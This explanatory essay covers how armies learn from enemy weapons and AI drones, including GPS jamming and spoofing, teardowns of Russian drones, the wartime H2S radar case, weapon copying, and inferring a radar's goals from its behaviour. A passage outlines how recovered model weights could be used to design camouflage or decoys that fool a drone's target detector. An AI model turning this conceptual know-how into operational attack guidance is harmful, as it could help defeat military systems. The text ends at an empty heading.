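# How militaries learn from the performance of enemy AI and navigation systems in the field

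## What does an army learn from an enemy's weapons in use?

Armed forces routinely study the weapons an enemy uses against them. A missile leaves wreckage where it lands, and anyone with a suitable receiver can pick up a radar's pulses. Even when a drone misses, its intended victims learn something about how it finds targets. These are all examples of performance data, which is anything that shows how a weapon or sensor works in use, such as its parts, signals, choices, hits and misses. The side under attack can use this data to develop a countermeasure, meaning a device, tactic or software change that makes the enemy system less effective. It can also copy the weapon or train its own systems on the data.

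The war in Ukraine has made the subject more pressing because both sides keep changing their drones and jammers, and some of the drones now carry AI. But most well-documented cases involve rockets, missiles and radars with little or no machine learning, so conclusions about AI are partly inferred from this older technology.

### How weapons find their way and their targets

Many guided weapons steer by satellite navigation. GPS, the American system, has 24 or more satellites about 20,000 km up, each broadcasting its own position and the exact time. A receiver notes when a signal arrives. As *How GPS Works*, a US government explainer, sets out, the distance to the satellite is then

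distance = c × (t₂ − t₁)

where t₁ is the time of sending, t₂ the time of arrival and c the speed of light, just under 300,000 km per second. One distance places the receiver somewhere on a sphere around the satellite, and further distances narrow this down. The receiver needs four satellites because it has four unknowns to solve for: three coordinates and the error of its own cheap clock. The clock matters a great deal, since an error of one millionth of a second amounts to 300 metres.

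Satellite navigation is vulnerable because its signal reaches the ground with less power than thermal noise, the faint background that all electronics produce, as *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing Monitoring Using Low-Cost COTS Receivers* (2025) explains. Jamming means drowning the signal in noise, which a nearby transmitter can easily do. The receiver then has no position to report, and the vehicle falls back on another method. *Deep Sequence-to-Sequence Models for GNSS Spoofing Detection* (2025) mentions terrain navigation and inertial navigation, which adds up measured accelerations and turns from the last known point. Spoofing means sending false signals so that the receiver computes a wrong position or time. It is harder to notice than jamming because the formula above still yields an answer. The US aviation regulator's guide for pilots, excerpted in RNT Foundation's *Updated GNSS Interference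 Resource Guide* (2026), warns that the effects of spoofing can set in late and persist after the false signals stop. Both techniques are forms of electronic warfare, which covers the use of radio and other electromagnetic energy to detect, disrupt or deceive enemy systems, as well as protection against such use.

A drone can steer by camera, which radio jamming does not affect. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's defence ministry explains how AI-enabled drones are disrupting Russian logistics* (2026) summarises a ministry report describing a neural network that locates the drone by comparing live images with stored satellite pictures. Finding the target is a separate task, done by a detector, a neural network trained on many labelled pictures. It draws boxes around objects in a camera frame and gives each a label, such as "tank", and a confidence score. In *NOVA* (2025), a research system for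 chasing moving targets, the software picks the box with the highest score in the first frame, and a smaller detector then follows that object through later frames. Military drones work in broadly the same way, but a person usually chooses the target. According to *Smart weapons*, by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, an operator makes the final decision, the drone locks on, and it can continue its approach even if jamming cuts the radio link. A programmer in Ukraine's National Guard, quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, calls this "task-level autonomy".

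A detector works considerably better when it is trained on pictures of its actual target. *Project SCOUT* (2026), which built an interceptor drone, took a general drone detector and trained it further on images of one small commercial drone. The detector's score rose from 0.878 to 0.955, where 1 is perfect and the box it draws around a drone counts as correct if it overlaps the true box by at least half. This result covers only one drone in one project, but it suggests why footage of an enemy's own equipment is worth collecting.

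### How the data reach the other side

The most direct way to learn about an enemy's weapon is to recover one and examine it. For *Disrupting Russian Air Defence Production* (2025), a study from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, researchers examined Russian air defence systems and took interceptor missiles apart. A teardown can identify a weapon's parts, design and sometimes its software. The study also drew on many non-public files from Russian arms companies, and often withholds their sources. Stolen or leaked files of this kind can show what wreckage does not, such as test results and plans for the next version. RUSI also recommends breaking into the software that Russian designers use.

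An army can learn about an enemy weapon by intercepting its emissions, without recovering a wreck. An active radar has to transmit, and its pulses travel one way to a listener but out and back to the radar itself. According to RUSI, a listener can generally detect a radar from about 50% further away than the radar can detect objects. American intelligence agencies constantly identify and catalogue enemy transmitters, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Electromagnetic Spectrum Operations* (2020), a US military doctrine publication. These catalogues help to establish a platform's signature, the pattern by which others can recognise it on radar, in infrared, by radio or by sight.

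An army can also learn from how a weapon behaves in combat. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 attack drone locks onto an armoured vehicle, veers off at the last moment and hits a pile of debris. The clip shows that the lock can fail, but not why. It would take many more clips to find out which surroundings cause the error.

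Both sides learn from hits, misses and interceptions. Ukrainian officers told RUSI that destroying one Russian air defence radar can take up to ten American ATACMS ballistic missiles. Russian crews at first fired far too many interceptors at each ATACMS, but later became much better at matching interceptor to target. They also soon learned to switch off their radars against HARM, an American missile that homes in on radar transmissions.

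An army can also get the data from an ally without facing the weapon itself. Litnarovych (2026), in *Ukraine is training AI to hunt Russian targets*, reports that Ukraine is offering Britain such technology. Sharing increases the risk of a leak, because every additional recipient could reveal the secret.

How much data an army needs depends on what it wants to do. To counter a weapon, it may need only a single fact, such as the frequency on which the weapon transmits. Much of the jamming that has made satellite-guided weapons inaccurate requires little more than that. Copying a weapon requires nearly complete knowledge of its design, as well as factories that can make the parts. Training one's own AI requires a large amount of data. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, for example, has 5 million labelled frames from the battlefield, showing tanks, artillery, infantry and drones.

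### The Rotterdam radar

H2S was a British radar of the Second World War that drew a rough map of the ground on a screen inside a bomber, so the crew could find a city at night or through cloud. Its cavity magnetron, a valve that produced strong pulses at very short wavelengths, let it work at about 9 cm, while German radars of the time used 50 cm or more. British officials argued for months over whether to fly it above Germany, because the core of the magnetron was a block of copper that would survive a crash. The alternative, a more fragile valve called the klystron, cut the output power by a factor of 20 to 30. In *My paper on the story of the magnetron*, Bernard Lovell, who led the H2S team, recalls calculating that belief in the magnetron's secrecy had delayed the equipment by six months.

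Bombers first used H2S radar in action on the night of 30 January 1943. Three nights later, a German night fighter shot down a Stirling bomber carrying a set near Rotterdam, and most of the set survived apart from the display.

The German committee in charge left 525 pages of minutes, so what followed is unusually well documented. Bauer (2009), in *The German Wartime Struggle to catch up with Allied Power Magnetron Technology*, goes through them meeting by meeting. The committee first met on 22 February, less than three weeks after the crash. It decided to build six copies of the British set, later 20. Copying was faster than designing a new set, which Bauer thinks would have taken at least a year, and it let engineers swap British and German parts.

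Each further crash helped the committee. By 17 March it had the remains of a second set, and the electronics firm Telefunken had apparently made and tested a copy of the magnetron. The display was too badly smashed to rebuild, so the engineers designed a simpler one. Prisoners confirmed under interrogation that H2S served mainly for navigation, and one German officer suggested taking a helpful prisoner on a test flight to compare the picture with the original. By 22 June a set made mostly of British modules had stood on top of a Berlin bunker, 40 metres up, and had flown in trials. The committee had also concluded by then that the British would probably move to even shorter wavelengths, which they did.

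Detectors took less work to build than a whole radar. The main one, Naxos, had a rotating aerial, a crystal detector and an amplifier, and showed the direction of incoming pulses as an arc on a screen. Korfu, a more elaborate receiver, could also measure the wavelength. During one night raid on Berlin, it measured British sets transmitting at between 8.9 and 9.3 cm. By October 1943, a Naxos on Telefunken's test tower was picking up the direction of bombers 180 to 200 km away.

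Getting detectors into aircraft took longer. The usual account is that night fighters flew with Naxos from September 1943, but according to the minutes of April 1944, 30 sets of the airborne version existed and the forces did not have them yet. Perhaps the early flights were trials. Either way, the obstacle was production, because good crystal detectors were scarce and workers built the first sets by hand. Magnetron production was worse, falling to five a month after bombs destroyed the works. A jammer called Roderich was planned at 300 a week, but valves ran short and the committee judged the jammer's power quite inadequate. Engineers also tried to disguise lakes from radar with floating reflectors, but found that an operator could make the lake reappear by turning down the sensitivity.

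German engineers understood the captured H2S radar within months but could not make enough equipment based on it. The full German version, called Berlin, was half the size of H2S and 60% lighter. About 35 sets had shipped by July 1944, some 17 months after the crash. Bauer estimates that industry built 500, of which perhaps 100 were operational when the war ended.

The Americans got the same invention more easily. Britain gave them the magnetron in 1940, after hesitating for fear that German intelligence would get the design, as Brittain (1985) relates in *The magnetron and the beginnings of the microwave age*. When American bomber crews in England needed to see through cloud in 1943, Lovell's team fitted H2S to their aircraft. American scientists quickly produced a 3 cm version, H2X, according to Lovell in *The situation with the Americans and the cavity magnetron*. German engineers recovered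 H2X too, from a crash near the Dutch village of Meddo.

The damage to Britain seems to have been smaller than the officials had feared. When reports of Naxos arrived in 1944, a Bomber Command study found that losses had fallen from 4% to 2% of sorties while the detector was in use. In the same period, the bombers had received a new display that warned of approaching fighters, so the effect of Naxos alone is unclear from the figures. The British did change their habits. In July 1944 a senior signals officer recommended keeping H2S switched off until the bombers were within 40 miles of enemy territory. The chairman of the German committee had predicted something like this seven months earlier.

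### What changes with software

H2S sets varied, and one of the German copies had a range of 60 to 70 km, far better than the rest, though nobody was quite sure why. Copies of a program do not vary in this way, so if a drone's detector mistakes debris for a vehicle, other drones with the same software and cameras will tend to make the same mistake in the same conditions. An enemy who finds the flaw once can use it against all of them. This is an inference from how such software works. RUSI makes a related point when it advises foreign buyers of Russian air defences to reassess how well these would resist cyberattack and technical compromise, but it is writing about missile systems and their supply chains, not trained models.

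Because the drones all run the same software, their owner can also send one correction to every drone. The British 3 cm version of the H2S radar needed new hardware and took most of 1943 to reach regular use. A software fix can be quicker, but someone still has to notice the fault, gather new examples, retrain the model and test it.

An army that captures a drone may also recover its trained model. Noah Sylvia, a RUSI analyst quoted in RUSI's *Ukraine's AI-enabled drones are trying to disrupt Russia's energy industry* (2024), describes a model that sits on a chip in the drone after training. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it does. An army that recovers the weights has white-box access, meaning it can see inside the model, and can test the model on thousands of pictures of its own vehicles to find the paint or netting that lowers the model's confidence.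 With black-box access, the army sees only inputs and outputs, for example by watching the drone fly, and learns much more slowly. Damage or encryption may leave a captured chip unreadable.

### Why the public evidence is partial

An army that finds a flaw in an enemy weapon gains by keeping quiet about it, as does an army that fixes a flaw in its own. Both sides also hold back some capabilities. According to RUSI, Russia has not fired its longest-range air defence missile, the 40N6, in Ukraine. Many radars also have wartime reserve modes, which are ways of operating that their owners don't use in peacetime so that nobody can study them beforehand.

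Published information about how these systems perform is often advertising. Shephard Media's *Russia claims to have developed AI-based aiming system for kamikaze drone* repeats a designer's figure of 90% accuracy without describing the test behind it. But the Institute for the Study of War reports that a Ukrainian manufacturer who had spent almost two years testing similar technology called it "raw" in May 2025. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says more than 70 AI and computer vision systems are now in use against enemy targets. It also says its own recognition software detects 70% of the enemy equipment in its video streams, but it gives no false alarm rate, without which the figure is hard to judge.

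Accounts of even eighty-year-old cases can conflict. In an interview for Web of Stories, Lovell recalls meeting the Telefunken engineer who had collected the wreckage near Rotterdam and written a complete description of the radar that same February. The engineer told him that Germany never used the magnetron because Hitler had ordered them to disregard it, but the committee's minutes describe a year and a half of work on copying it.

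## What does a captured weapon give away, and can it be copied?

Ukraine publishes much of what it finds inside Russian weapons. Its military intelligence agency lists the parts, their makers and sometimes their suppliers on a website so that partner countries can cut off the supply. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *War&Sanctions* (2026), for example, announces 35 newly identified electronic components. Because the aim is to cut off supply, the published findings show much more about where the parts came from than about how well the weapons work. The agency presumably keeps its most useful findings to itself.

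### Taking a weapon apart

A teardown starts with whatever survived the crash, which is sometimes most of the weapon. Some of the AI-equipped drones that Russia sent against the city of Zaporizhzhia in 2026 failed to explode and stayed largely intact, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation. Specialists take the weapon apart and identify each part from its shape and markings. Some manufacturers try to prevent this. Faragasso's *Russian Lancet-3 Kamikaze Drone Filled with Foreign Parts* reports that tape covers the logo on the electric motor in photographs of Russia's Lancet-3 attack drone, but that analysts still recognised the motor as a Czech model popular with hobbyists.

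The specialists then work out what each part does and how the parts connect, and look for anything left in the memory. Some units do this routinely. In *Що бачить російський дрон*, a Ukrainian-language report for Radio Svoboda, Matiushenko describes a hidden workshop where electronic warfare specialists analyse the construction, software and radio frequencies of Russian drones almost without a break.

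Three newer weapons show what such work produces. The V2U is a small attack drone with a 1.2-metre wingspan that flies at about 60 km/h for up to an hour, according to Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone*. Ukrainian intelligence first noticed it at a public event in Kazan, Russia, in September 2024, nine months before releasing its findings, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). The MS series is a new version of the Shahed-136, an Iranian-designed long-range attack drone, and Ukrainian forces shot one down in the Sumy region in June 2025. The S-71M Monochrome is a Russian air-launched cruise missile. The table combines the agency's announcement on the missile with two press summaries of its findings on the drones: Hubina's *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (2025)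 and Khrystoforov's *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals contents of new Shahed drone with AI*.

| | V2U (June 2025) | Shahed MS (June 2025) | S-71M (August 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | Nvidia Jetson Orin in a Chinese Leetop minicomputer | Nvidia Jetson Orin | Nvidia Jetson Orin |
| Camera | Japanese Sony image sensor | Infrared camera | Not named |
| Navigation | One GPS module | Eight-channel Iranian "Nasir" satellite receiver, resistant to jamming | Not named |
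| Modem | LTE (mobile phone network) modem with a Ukrainian SIM card | Radio modem, plus a unit for sending video, telemetry or group commands | Not named |
| Inference | Navigates by camera; finds and selects targets itself | Compares camera images with stored models to home in on a target or choose one | May use AI |

Analysts can infer how a captured drone behaves from its parts, as they did with the V2U's navigation. The drone has one plain GPS module. Ukrainian jamming makes satellite navigation unreliable near the front, so a designer who still depended on it would probably have fitted more than that. The drone also has a camera and a computer that can process video, so Ukrainian intelligence assumed that it compares live pictures with stored photographs of the terrain. The parts fit this explanation, but the designers may also have been saving money. Finding the stored photographs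 would be much stronger evidence, and specialists found some in another Russian drone, the Molniya.

The Shahed MS has the same computer as the V2U but an improved satellite receiver, so its designers had not given up on satellite navigation. Militarnyi's *Russia Receives Upgraded Shahed-136 Drone With Thermal Guidance* reports that the drone's materials and electronics layout suggested to Ukrainian analysts that Iran had built it, though some changes may come from joint work with Russia. Ukrinform's *New deadly Shaheds now fitted with camera, AI* adds that the drone could also be used for reconnaissance.

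The most immediately useful find in the V2U was probably the modem. It let an operator fly the drone over Ukraine's own mobile network using a Ukrainian SIM card, which Ukraine can trace and block. But V2Us recovered in October and November 2025 had no modem, according to *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. It is unclear whether Russian engineers removed the modem because Ukraine had found it or because the drone no longer needed it.

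The S-71M announcement is much less detailed and identifies only the computer. Markings on the module show that it was made in March 2025, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). A civilian American product thus went from the production line into a Russian missile and then to a Ukrainian laboratory in at most 17 months, despite export restrictions. Ukraine had published a fuller breakdown of the sister missile, the S-71K, in April 2026, with its subsystems and an interactive 3D model, according to Udoshi in *Ukraine conflict*.

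### What the hardware does not show

A Jetson Orin is a small computer for robots and machine vision that costs a few hundred dollars. Nvidia confirmed to The New York Times that photographs from Ukraine showed one. The Insider reports that the company denied selling them in Russia but said it could not track every resale.

Anyone can load any program onto such a module, so finding one in a missile shows that the missile could run a neural network, but not whether it does, what pictures the network learned from or how often it makes mistakes. Ukrainian intelligence wrote only that the module in the S-71M "may indicate" AI. A Ukrainian general quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field testing deadly next gen AI drone* went further, describing the new Shahed as a "digital predator" that identifies targets by itself. The published parts are consistent with his description, but they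 don't show how well the drone identifies targets.

Missing parts are often better evidence. A drone can carry a powerful processor and barely use it, but it cannot run a large neural network without one. The Russian company Kronshtadt advertised AI assistance for its Orion drone. When Ukrainian specialists took captured Orions apart, they found many ordinary American components but no computer of the kind needed for advanced AI on board, and CSIS concluded that the aircraft was conventionally piloted with some automated help. (The company had also advertised AI in the operator's workstation on the ground, which a wrecked aircraft cannot confirm or rule out.)

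The Zaporizhzhia drones were Molniyas, cheap fixed-wing drones built of foam and plywood. They had cameras and Jetson modules but no antennas for contact with an operator. About six flew together on 6 July 2026, and none of them transmitted radio signals. Ukrainian experts concluded that the drones had chosen their final targets themselves. This argument is stronger than the one about the V2U's single GPS module, because the wreckage and the radio silence independently support it.

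A teardown also describes only one version of a weapon. In April 2026 CSIS wrote that the Molniya's vision system locked onto any moving object with strong contrast and could not identify it. The Molniyas over Zaporizhzhia a few months later had software trained on particular kinds of object. An analyst who relied on the earlier description would have underestimated them.

Even careful accounts of the software can be hard to reconcile. CSIS says that the V2U "reportedly" runs YOLOv5, a detector that anyone can download, but also that the drone recognises things by contrast, shape and motion rather than by classifying them. YOLOv5 normally gives a class label to everything it finds, so one of these statements is probably imprecise. Accounts of the hardware differ too. CSIS identifies the Leetop board as the A603, while Hubina identifies it as the A203. Perhaps the two boards came from different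 batches.

### Why the model is worth more than the chip

The best public view inside a captured AI weapon comes from a Molniya drone that exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July and killed three people. Ukrainian officials said its computer was not encrypted, so experts could examine the terrain images and code. Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026) reports that the code showed which categories of object the system had learned to recognise, including petrol station infrastructure. The drone was apparently looking for propane tanks but failed to get round a building.

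A list of categories tells a defender which sites need protection. It doesn't tell them what sort of protection would fool the drone. For that they would need the weights. A trained detector works like a fixed formula:

score = f(picture, weights)

Here f is the network's structure, which may be public, as it is for YOLOv5. The score is the detector's confidence that the picture contains, say, a fuel tank. An army that recovers the weights has white-box access, so it can calculate the score for any picture.

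An army that has the weights of a drone's targeting model could start with a photograph of one of its own fuel tanks, digitally add netting or paint, and check whether the score falls below the level at which the drone would attack. If it doesn't, the army changes the pattern and tries again. It can also use the weights to calculate which small changes to the picture would lower the score fastest. To design a decoy, it looks for the cheapest object that scores as highly as a real tank. A computer can run thousands of these trials in an afternoon, and the enemy learns nothing from them. With only black-box access, the army would get perhaps one trial per drone and couldn't choose the conditions.

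A pattern that fools the detector on a screen would still need testing outdoors, because it may fail in low sun or from a different angle, and the drone may combine its detector with other sensors. The enemy can also retrain the model, and the old weights may then be a poor guide to the new version. Even so, the weights would be far more useful than the chip, which either side can buy from a reseller.

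As of early December 2026, no one appears to have publicly confirmed recovering model weights from a captured weapon. The Molniya is the closest case. Meduza and The Insider mention images and code but not weights. But a drone with no radio link must carry its weights on board, and the Molniya's computer was unencrypted, so the experts may well have had access to them. Ukraine would have reason to keep that quiet. According to CSIS, specialists also recovered software from the V2U that suggested a courier version was in development.

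The Hornet is an American-made attack drone that Ukraine uses against supply routes up to 150 km behind the front. In May 2026 Euromaidan Press' *Russia captures Hornet AI drone that Ukraine uses to cut logistics* reported that Russian forces had taken one apart but had not obtained the software that makes it effective. In December Dmitry Kuzyakin, the head designer of a Russian drone centre, said his engineers had now got into the drone's "brains". According to *Российские инженеры взломали мозг украинского дрона "Хорнет"* (Mironov, 2026), a report on the Russian state news site Vesti, they ran the software through simulated missions and attacks until they understood how it worked. Kuzyakin said this also gave them access to Ukrainian protocols and data libraries.

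If this is true, Russia can do much of what the previous paragraphs describe. Anyone with the complete software can run unlimited trials in a simulator, even without being able to interpret the weights. But the only source for the claim is one designer, who has an interest in sounding successful and gave no test results.

### What Russia says it learned from Western weapons

Colonel General Vasily Trushin, a deputy chief of Russia's General Staff, said that specialists examined more than 90 pieces of captured Western equipment in 2024, including ATACMS missiles, M777 howitzers and NLAW anti-tank weapons. He said that the findings went into requirements for new Russian weapons and that troops received briefings on the weak points of the captured ones. Defensemirror.com's *Russia Studied Some 90 Captured Western Weapons to Improve Its Air Defense* (2025) summarises his interview with the defence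 ministry's newspaper.

Trushin also said that Russia had modified more than 190 of its own systems. He linked these changes to the monitoring of about 500 Russian models in combat, some of which had lost effectiveness within months, rather than to the study of the 90 captured items.

Trushin credited research with helping air defences against ATACMS and the Storm Shadow cruise missile. He also said Russian precision weapons were at least 90% effective despite Ukrainian electronic warfare, but did not define effectiveness. These are all Russian claims. Ukrainian officers did tell RUSI that Russian crews got better at engaging ATACMS, which fits Trushin's account, but practice alone could explain much of the improvement.

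On 1 July 2024 the Russian state agency RIA showed a video of a masked man examining what he said was an intact guidance system from an ATACMS, with labels tracing it to a US Army store in Alabama. Osborn's *Russia is studying an intact U.S. ATACMS missile guidance system, says RIA* notes that Reuters could not verify the equipment. The man said the unit would show how the missile is controlled in flight. A retired Russian colonel expected Russia to use it to adjust its interceptors and jammers. Neither mentioned building a Russian ATACMS, and Russia already has its own ballistic missiles.

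### When copying works

The classic example of a successful copy is the K-13, the Soviet version of the American Sidewinder, a heat-seeking air-to-air missile. In September 1958 a Taiwanese fighter fired a Sidewinder that lodged in a Chinese MiG-17 without exploding, and the MiG's pilot flew home with it. China passed the missile to the Soviet Union, whose engineers had a copy ready within about two years. The Sidewinder's design was unusually simple. One heat-sensitive cell sat behind a spinning mirror, and small wheels in the tail fins, spun by the airflow, kept the missile from rolling. An engineer could see nearly everything that made it work by examining it. Soviet industry was already making air-to-air missiles, so it also had the people and factories to copy it. Gennady Sokolovsky, a senior engineer at the bureau that made the K-13, later compared the Sidewinder to a university course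 in missile construction.

Iran had a harder task with the RQ-170, a secret American reconnaissance drone that came down almost undamaged on its territory in December 2011. Iran said it had taken control of the aircraft electronically, while American officials blamed a malfunction. In 2014 Iran displayed a full-size copy, and it later built a family of smaller drones with the same flying-wing shape. Israel shot one down in 2018. Iran was therefore able to copy the shape and make use of it. But a stealth aircraft also depends on its coatings, its engine installation and very precise manufacture, and there is no public evidence that the Iranian versions are as hard to detect by radar as the original or carry comparable sensors.

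The United States has since copied an Iranian weapon, the Shahed-136 one-way attack drone. SpektreWorks, an Arizona company, developed the US version, LUCAS (Low-cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System), from a target drone that imitated the Shahed for training. LUCAS is smaller than the Shahed and carries a lighter warhead, so it isn't a part-for-part copy. It costs about $35,000. The Pentagon displayed it in July 2025, and on 28 February 2026 US Central Command announced that it had used such drones in combat for the first time, against Iran.

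That was almost three and a half years after Russia began firing Shaheds at Ukraine, longer than the Soviet engineers needed for the K-13. The US military probably took a long time to decide that it wanted a cheap and fairly slow weapon of this kind. The technology can hardly explain the delay, because the Shahed is a simple aircraft with a piston engine.

In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), an article in the journal International Security, Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue that latecomers have become much less able to catch up cheaply by copying as weapons have grown more complex. Many scholars had assumed they could, since the leader has already paid for the research. By Gilli and Gilli's count, a combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Each part can interfere with others in ways that show up only in testing. Engineers and firms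 learn much of how to fix such problems through experience, which a spy can't steal and a teardown doesn't reveal. A copier also needs laboratories, test ranges and suppliers nearly as good as the original maker's.

Gilli and Gilli compare two cases. Before the First World War, Germany quickly built rivals to HMS Dreadnought, Britain's revolutionary battleship, because its existing industry could do most of the work. China, they argue, struggled to match the American F-22 stealth fighter despite extensive cyber espionage. The second case looks weaker than it did in 2019, since China has now built its own stealth fighter, the J-20, in large numbers. But that took many years and enormous investment, roughly as they would predict, and it is still unclear how close the J-20 comes to the F-22.

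Cheap drones seem easier to copy because both sides in the war buy parts from the same global market. An engineer who identifies a motor or a camera can often order one. Russia's early Molniya drones reportedly cost about $300, and civilian engineers and volunteers first assembled them in garages. Russia launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s in September 2025, compared with about 400 of the more expensive Lancets, according to CSIS. Designs also spread without a captured example. Faragasso points out that a newer version of the Lancet looks very similar to Israel's Hero-120.

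But even cheap drones take industrial capacity to build in large numbers. Russia got the Shahed from Iran with Iranian help, which gave it far more to work from than a wreck would have, and it still had to set up a large factory at Alabuga in Tatarstan to build thousands of them. Copying a drone also doesn't end the dependence on commercial parts. Russian engineers understand what Nvidia's Jetson modules do, yet they keep using them. CSIS counted 705 AI-related components in Russian unmanned systems, and American companies supplied 57% of the processors and 69% of the memory among them.

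Gilli and Gilli's theory fits software least well. Model weights are numbers, so anyone who can read them can copy them exactly, with none of the trouble that German engineers had with the magnetron. But the copier does not get the labelled pictures or the staff needed to retrain the model when conditions change. A captured model has also been trained to find its captor's equipment, so a Russian detector recognises Ukrainian targets, including Western vehicles that Russia does not use. Ukraine could get some use out of it because both armies use many of the same Soviet-designed tanks, but it would usually do better to train its own model to find Russian forces.

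## What can be learned by watching a system act?

An army that has not recovered a weapon's software still has black-box access, because it can watch the weapon work. It might hope to learn the system's goal, which would help predict the system's next move, or where the system makes mistakes. The most developed research on inferring goals concerns radar and consists of theory and computer simulation. The best evidence on finding mistakes comes from the board game Go, where researchers repeatedly beat one of the strongest programs in the world.

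### Inferring a radar's aim

A simple radar sweeps the sky in a fixed pattern, but a cognitive radar adapts its transmissions to what it senses in order to meet a goal. For example, it might spend longer on a drone that keeps swerving than on one that flies straight. An enemy who knew the goal could predict such changes and design jamming to exploit them.

*Identifying Cognitive Radars* (Krishnamurthy, Angley and colleagues, 2020) describes how a drone might discover a radar's goal using a form of inverse reinforcement learning, a way of inferring what a system is trying to achieve from its observed choices. The drone varies how it flies, and the radar reacts by dividing its effort differently. A list of numbers, the probe α, describes each variation in flight, and a list of the same length, the response β, describes how the radar divides its effort.

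In one version, the observer flies several drones at once. Each number in α measures how precisely the radar can already predict one drone's position, so it is high for a drone in steady flight and low for one that swerves. Each number in β is the share of time the radar's beam spends on that drone, which a receiver on board can estimate. In another version, the observer flies only one drone, and α describes how strongly it manoeuvres, while β describes how precisely the radar measures each part of its motion.

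The theory treats the radar like a shopper with a fixed budget. The numbers in α are prices, and those in β are the quantities the radar buys:

choose β to make U(β) as large as possible, subject to α·β ≤ 1

Here α·β is the sum of each price multiplied by its quantity. The utility function U scores how well a division of effort serves the radar's goal. The method assumes that more effort on any item always raises the score, so the radar uses its whole budget. With several drones, the budget caps the average precision of the radar's tracks. A predictable drone has a high price, so the radar has reason to give more time to the unpredictable ones.

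The observer doesn't know U. After recording several probes and responses, it can only ask whether any utility function would explain them all. The economist Sydney Afriat published a test for this in 1967, with real shoppers in mind. The observer looks for two numbers, φ and λ, for each observation, such that every λ is positive and

φₛ − φₖ ≤ λₖ αₖ·(βₛ − βₖ) for every pair of observations k and s

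The number φₖ is the score of response k, and λₖ is how much the score would rise with a little more budget at that moment. The right-hand side is the extra budget response s would have used at the prices of observation k, converted into score. If response s would have used no more budget than the response the radar actually chose, its score cannot be higher. If it would have used more, its score can be higher by at most the right-hand side.

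These inequalities are linear, so a computer can quickly check whether they have a solution. Fifty observations give 100 unknowns and 2,450 inequalities, which is a small problem by modern standards. A solution exists if and only if at least one utility function of this kind explains everything the radar did.

### A worked example

Suppose the radar divides its effort between two items, and the observer sends the probes (1, 2) and (2, 1). Under the first probe, each unit of the second item uses twice as much of the radar's budget as a unit of the first. The second probe reverses this ratio. Two radars respond as follows, each using its full budget of 1.

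| | Response to (1, 2) | Response to (2, 1) | Cost of each response under the other probe | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar A | (0.6, 0.2) | (0.2, 0.6) | 1.4 | Passes |
| Radar B | (0.2, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.2) | 0.8 | Fails |

Radar A mostly chooses whatever uses few resources. Each of its responses would have exceeded its resource limit under the other probe, so the two choices cannot conflict.

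Under the probe (1, 2), Radar B chose (0.2, 0.4), which used its full budget, although (0.4, 0.2) would have used only 0.8. Economists would say that (0.2, 0.4) is revealed preferred to (0.4, 0.2). Under the probe (2, 1), the radar chose (0.4, 0.2), although (0.2, 0.4) would again have used only 0.8. Each response is therefore revealed preferred to the other, and no utility function can rank each one above the other.

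The inequalities give the same result. For Radar A they reduce to φ₂ − φ₁ ≤ 0.4λ₁ and φ₁ − φ₂ ≤ 0.4λ₂, and setting both φs to 0 and both λs to 1 satisfies them. For Radar B the right-hand sides are −0.2λ₁ and −0.2λ₂. Adding the two inequalities gives 0 ≤ −0.2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible because both λs are positive.

### Why the answer is a set of possible aims

Radar A's inequalities have many solutions. Raising φ₂ to 0.3 and leaving the other numbers alone also works, but the radar would then rate its second response above its first, whereas the original solution rated them equally. Each solution produces its own utility function:

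U(β) = the smallest value, over all observations k, of φₖ + λₖ αₖ·(β − βₖ)

Any utility function that ranks the options in the same order would explain a system's choices equally well. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, Krishnamurthy (2025) restates and extends the theory, and argues that a single best estimate of the utility is therefore not useful and that the observer should keep the whole set of functions that explain the choices.

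The set still allows predictions, because the radar's next response has to be consistent with its earlier ones. If the observer sends Radar A the probe (1.25, 1.25), the radar can choose any two amounts that add up to 0.8, so the first amount could be anything from 0 to 0.8. But a first amount below 0.2 would conflict with the radar's earlier choice of (0.2, 0.6), and one above 0.6 would conflict with its choice of (0.6, 0.2). The observer can therefore predict that the first amount will lie between 0.2 and 0.6, which rules out half of the possibilities. Further probes could narrow the range.

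Two observed responses are weak evidence that a radar has a goal. A radar that split its budget at random would pass the test above about eight times out of nine. It would fail only if both responses fell in the third of their range that was also within budget under the other probe. More probes make passing by chance less likely, as long as they differ in ways that let the responses conflict.

Measurement noise can make a radar with a consistent goal appear inconsistent. Krishnamurthy calculates the smallest error allowance that would make the recorded responses consistent with a goal, then compares it with the allowance that noise alone would probably require. The observer can set the risk of wrongly rejecting a goal-seeking radar at, say, 5%. The test requires knowing how the noise behaves, and it does not similarly limit the risk of accepting a radar that has no goal.

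The observer can reduce the risk of a wrong acceptance by choosing better probes. Krishnamurthy's algorithm nudges all the numbers in the probes up or down at random, estimates how often the test errs in each case, and moves in the better direction. This is easy in a simulation, but against a real radar each step would require flying more drones within its range. One measure of how close a radar comes to passing is the largest share of the observations that a single utility function can explain, which is half for Radar B.

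Krishnamurthy also shows how a target could test whether several radars are working together. The target would need to measure the total signal power from all of them and at least part of each radar's contribution.

*Adversarial Radar Inference* (Krishnamurthy, Pattanayak and colleagues, 2020) describes a related method. The radar acts on its current estimate of the drone's position, so the drone can work backwards from the radar's actions to that estimate and check it against its actual position. The basic calculation requires a good deal of information about the radar, including how it turns an estimate into an action. An army that had all this information about an enemy radar would probably have got much of it from wreckage or stolen files.

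### How a radar can hide its aim

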